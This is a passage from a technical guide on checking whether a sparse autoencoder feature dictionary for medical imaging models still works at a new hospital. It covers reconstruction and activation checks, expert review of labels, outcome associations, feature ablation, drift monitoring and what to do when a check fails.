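To check reconstruction, the new hospital rescales its own embeddings with the original hospital's mean and standard deviation, runs the dictionary on them, and divides each squared error by the embedding's squared length. It then has to compare the result with the original hospital's error on the same kind of sample. Zafeiriou and colleagues' dictionary had a typical error of 0.21 on test biopsies from the original hospital and 0.16 on tissue cores from another collection. The lower error may reflect the type of sample, so it doesn't show that the dictionary suits other hospitals better.

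If the error is high, the hospital can repeat the calculation with its own mean and standard deviation. If the error then returns to normal, the embeddings have probably shifted uniformly, which is easy to correct. This step follows from how the SAE works, but researchers don't seem to have tested it as a way to diagnose failed transfer.

Individual features may still be useful when a dictionary's error is high. Antal and colleagues compared their SAE with a simple alternative that kept only the model's internal numbers that passed a threshold. The alternative left 81% of the variation unexplained, against 0.2% for the SAE. Yet simple rules were slightly better at predicting when the alternative's features fired, with a typical correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.70. A hospital whose dictionary fails this check should, however, distrust any claim that the model doesn't use a cue.

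For the activation check, the hospital calculates how often each feature fires and how strongly. Suppose a feature fires on 5% of 2,000 scans at the original hospital and 8% of 2,000 at the new one. If the true rates were the same, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 9,000.

That is weaker evidence in a dictionary of 4,285 features, because at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 214 features would appear to change even if none had. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000012 for the whole dictionary and 0.0025 for 20 features. The change from 5% to 8% passes only the threshold for 20 features, so it helps to choose the important features before looking at the data. With a very large sample, even a trivial change will pass, so the hospital should also decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

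A changed activation rate is a reason to look at the scans, because a difference in patients could explain it. Paired scans, made by running the same slides through different scanners, help because the patients are the same. They also allow a test of the predictor without new diagnoses. Zafeiriou and colleagues' system graded scans of the same 323 biopsies from different scanners. Its grades for the Leica scans agreed at 0.87 with its grades for the Grundium scans and at 0.74 with those for the Hamamatsu scans, where 1 is perfect agreement.

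Another 16 biopsies dropped out because the system split their Hamamatsu scans into fragments too small to grade. A hospital should count such failures, because comparing only the remaining scans would miss them.

### Reading local cases

To check a feature's label, experts read local scans that activate the feature and judge whether the label fits each one. These scans should be a random sample from the full range of activation strengths, with one scan per patient. Mixing in scans that don't activate the feature keeps the experts from knowing the expected answer. The label's precision is the share of activating scans that it fits. The baseline is its precision at the original hospital, measured the same way.

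If the precision is about 0.9, the number of firing scans needed to estimate it to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 139$$

A small test can easily give the wrong result for a label. With 40 cases per label, Holland and colleagues' pass mark of 75% required 30 correct answers. If the answers were independent, a label with a true accuracy of 70% would pass about 31% of the time, and one with 80% would fail about 16% of the time. The researchers also told the language model that exactly half the cases belonged to the feature, which a doctor reading local scans wouldn't know.

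Reading 139 firing scans for each of Glyph's 4,285 features would take about 596,000 readings, or almost 20,000 hours at two minutes each. An audit that relies on 20 features would take 2,780 readings, or about 93 hours. A second reader would double the hours.

For features that seldom fire, finding enough scans can take years, as it does for rare findings in a test of accuracy.

A hospital could begin by reading 30 scans on which each feature fires and investigating any label that is wrong on seven or more. A label with a precision of 0.9 would reach that limit only about 3% of the time, while one whose precision had fallen to 0.7 would reach it about 84% of the time. Checking 20 features this way takes 600 readings. Even if all 20 labels had a precision of 0.9, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one reached the limit, so a label that does should get the remaining 109 readings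 before it is rejected.

Precision does not measure how many cases a feature misses. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays an AI system has called normal, and a hospital could do the same with scans on which a feature does not fire. This works poorly for rare findings. If a finding affects 1% of patients and the feature misses all of them, a random sample of 139 such scans would still contain no cases about a quarter of the time. It is more efficient to start with patients diagnosed by another test and count how often the feature fires on their scans.

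### Associations with local outcomes

An association can be significant at two hospitals and still be much weaker at one of them. A direct comparison uses the logarithms of the odds ratios and their standard errors:

$$z = \frac{\beta_{\text{home}}-\beta_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{home}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{new}}^2}}$$

The original hospital's figure should come from patients who weren't used to select the association, because selection tends to inflate it. For example, the adjusted odds ratio between Glyph's cirrhosis feature, R85, and liver abscess and other consequences of chronic liver disease was 3.15 in the held-out Stanford patients and 1.87 at the Mayo Clinic. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 0.21 and 0.09 for the log odds ratios, so $z$ is about 2.3 and the p-value for the difference is about 0.02.

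This only hints that the association is weaker, since a search through thousands of associations would turn up many such differences by chance. Holland and colleagues also chose the adjustment variables separately at each site, so the two figures aren't adjusted for exactly the same things. A hospital that wants to compare associations should use the same adjustment variables at each site.

The correction for multiple tests affects how many patients this check needs. For a rare outcome, the required number of cases is roughly

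$$\left(\frac{z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}}}{\beta}\right)^2$$

With 20 tests and an 80% chance of detecting a true association, $z_{\text{threshold}}$ is 3.02 and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 then requires about 91 cases, and detecting an odds ratio of 1.2 requires about 450. Testing all 4,285 features against one outcome raises the number of cases needed for an odds ratio of 1.5 to about 166. The Mayo Clinic data include 228 scans that preceded a first diagnosis of sepsis but only 25 that preceded a first diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, so failing to find an association with Alzheimer's there would be weak evidence that none exists.

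Holland and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It accepts the $k$ smallest of the $m$ p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$. In the held-out Stanford patients, it accepted 3,095 of 4,463, so the threshold was 0.05 × 3,095/4,463, or about 0.035. The threshold for the same feature would be stricter in a group where fewer of the other associations held.

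A hospital that also checks the whole prediction model will need more detailed sample-size methods. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* describes the software tool pmvalsampsize, which calculates how many patients a hospital needs to estimate precisely the AUC, the accuracy of the predicted risks and the clinical benefit. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* proposes a Bayesian alternative.

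The number of patients needed varies widely. For a model of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels, *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* needed at least 330 patients, including 33 with large aneurysms. *Predicting high health care use in patients with spinal disorder* used the same tool and needed 3,085.

Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a precise result. The Kawasaki study tested its model on 443 patients, 43 of whom had the outcome, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC still ran from 0.61 to 0.77. These methods apply to a predictor's overall performance, and there seems to be no equivalent for a feature dictionary.

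### Switching features off

The last check is to set a feature to zero on local cases and measure how much the predictor's output changes. This takes little compute, but the vendor of a commercial model may not give a hospital the necessary access.

Removing any active features disturbs a predictor somewhat, so this check needs its own baseline. Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the features named after each Gleason growth pattern, then removed 20 random sets of unnamed features of the same size and similar activity. The table shows how the number of areas classed as each pattern changed on 100 slides from the original hospital:

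| Pattern | Named features removed | Range for random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The named features had the largest effect each time. For a given pattern, that would happen by chance once in 21 times, which is rare enough for one test but not for 20. Reaching the 0.0025 threshold would take at least 399 random sets.

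Removing one group of features can also increase other predictions. Without the features for well-formed glands, the network classed 52% more areas as pattern 4. A hospital should therefore record every output, not just the one it expects to fall.

A check at a new hospital should compare the average changes per unit of activation between hospitals, not the totals. If the predictor is a simple weighted sum, a mismatch would mean that the new hospital has a different version of the predictor. This comparison is still only a proposal.

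### Which features to check first

A hospital should first check the 20 or so features named in the audit's conclusions, starting with those that have a large effect per unit of activation, even if they rarely fired at the original hospital. The tissue-fold feature in the earlier example is one of these.

The next features to check are those whose activation has changed. A simple way to rank them is to multiply the change in each feature's average activation by its weight, meaning its effect per unit of activation. A feature with a weight of zero then ranks last, however much its activation has changed. Features for rare but serious findings are also worth checking, whatever their rank.

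This ranking is inferred from how predictors combine features, and researchers have not yet tested it in a hospital. It also leaves out features that the audit did not identify, so the checks that take little effort should still cover the whole dictionary.

### Monitoring over time

A dictionary that passes once may stop working later. Researchers have tested several ways to monitor embeddings without waiting for diagnoses and found that a large shift often does no harm.

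Guan and Zhou used a frozen model to detect tumours at the two new hospitals. By one distance measure, the embeddings shifted about 130 times as much as the baseline at one hospital and 270 times as much at the other. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at the hospital with the smaller shift and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the one with the larger shift. A measure based on the model's confidence followed the loss of accuracy more closely.

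Badea and colleagues show why this can happen. Their classifiers turn an embedding $h$ of 1,024 numbers into five scores, $Wh + b$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the embedding leaves every score the same if $W\delta = 0$, and there are 1,019 independent directions for such changes. When the researchers made such changes, a monitor of the embeddings raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the scores raised none.

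They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the score monitor in 52%. Measures based on the output predicted errors in the probabilities better, but an embedding measure predicted losses in AUC best, so using both kinds of measure seems sensible. Neither classifier had reached the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers set in advance, so the results may differ for better models.

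Monitoring individual features could show what has changed, such as more blur or fluid. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes using a TopK SAE to recognise inputs unlike the training data. No published study seems to have followed a medical feature dictionary at a working hospital over time.

But hospitals have monitored ordinary inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model used to choose patients for nurse follow-up at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of LDH, a blood test for tissue damage. Researchers then ran the model with and without a correction for the shift. The paper implies that LDH had too little weight to affect the final scores, but a similar shift in a more important test could have changed them.

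*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier systems that detect gradual changes with CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations. If a feature normally fires on five of a week's 100 scans, a chart might add up each week's firings above six. Weeks with 8, 9, 7 and 8 firings would bring the total to 8, although no single week would look very unusual.

### When to repeat the checks

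*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, protocols, patient populations and image-processing methods as reasons a model may get worse. It recommends periodic tests and "stop rules", which set out in advance when a hospital will stop using a model. The same changes are good reasons to recheck a dictionary, but they don't all require the same checks.

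When a laboratory replaces a scanner, it should scan a set of slides on both machines before removing the old one. It can then repeat the reconstruction and activation checks on the paired images and ask experts to review only the features that changed. For a new staining method, it can apply the old and new stains to neighbouring slices of the same tissue.

A new version of the foundation model produces different embeddings, so the old dictionary may no longer apply and the hospital has to repeat every check. If only the predictor has changed, the features and their labels stay the same, so the hospital needs to repeat just the effect check.

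Changes in diagnosis coding affect the associations between image features and diagnoses, but not the image features themselves. If a model reads diagnosis codes, its features need all the checks because its inputs have changed. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes software that compares how often each code appears in different periods and is meant to identify why the pattern has changed. The demonstration uses artificial codes, and the paper warns that the software can misclassify a change, so people still have to review its alarms.

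### What to do after a failed check

The fix depends on what failed. If a feature consistently responds to something other than what its label describes, such as a chest drain instead of a pneumothorax, the hospital can relabel it and keep the dictionary. If the features fire on the right patients but reconstruction is poor, the geometric repair by Lim and colleagues may help, though nobody seems to have tried it on a medical dictionary.

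If many features activate on the wrong inputs, the hospital needs to refit the dictionary on its own data. It will then have to write new labels and train several dictionaries with different seeds to see which features recur.

If the feature's association with later liver transplantation doesn't hold at the new hospital, the feature may still detect cirrhosis correctly, but the hospital can't use it as a sign that a transplant will follow. If the feature's effect on the model's output has changed, the audit's explanation of what drives the predictions doesn't apply at that hospital, which should repeat that part of the audit.

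Some checks will be inconclusive because the hospital has too few cases. It can wait for more cases or combine its data with a similar hospital's. Until then, it should withdraw any claim that depends on the unchecked feature, even if the claim is still true at the hospital where the audit took place.
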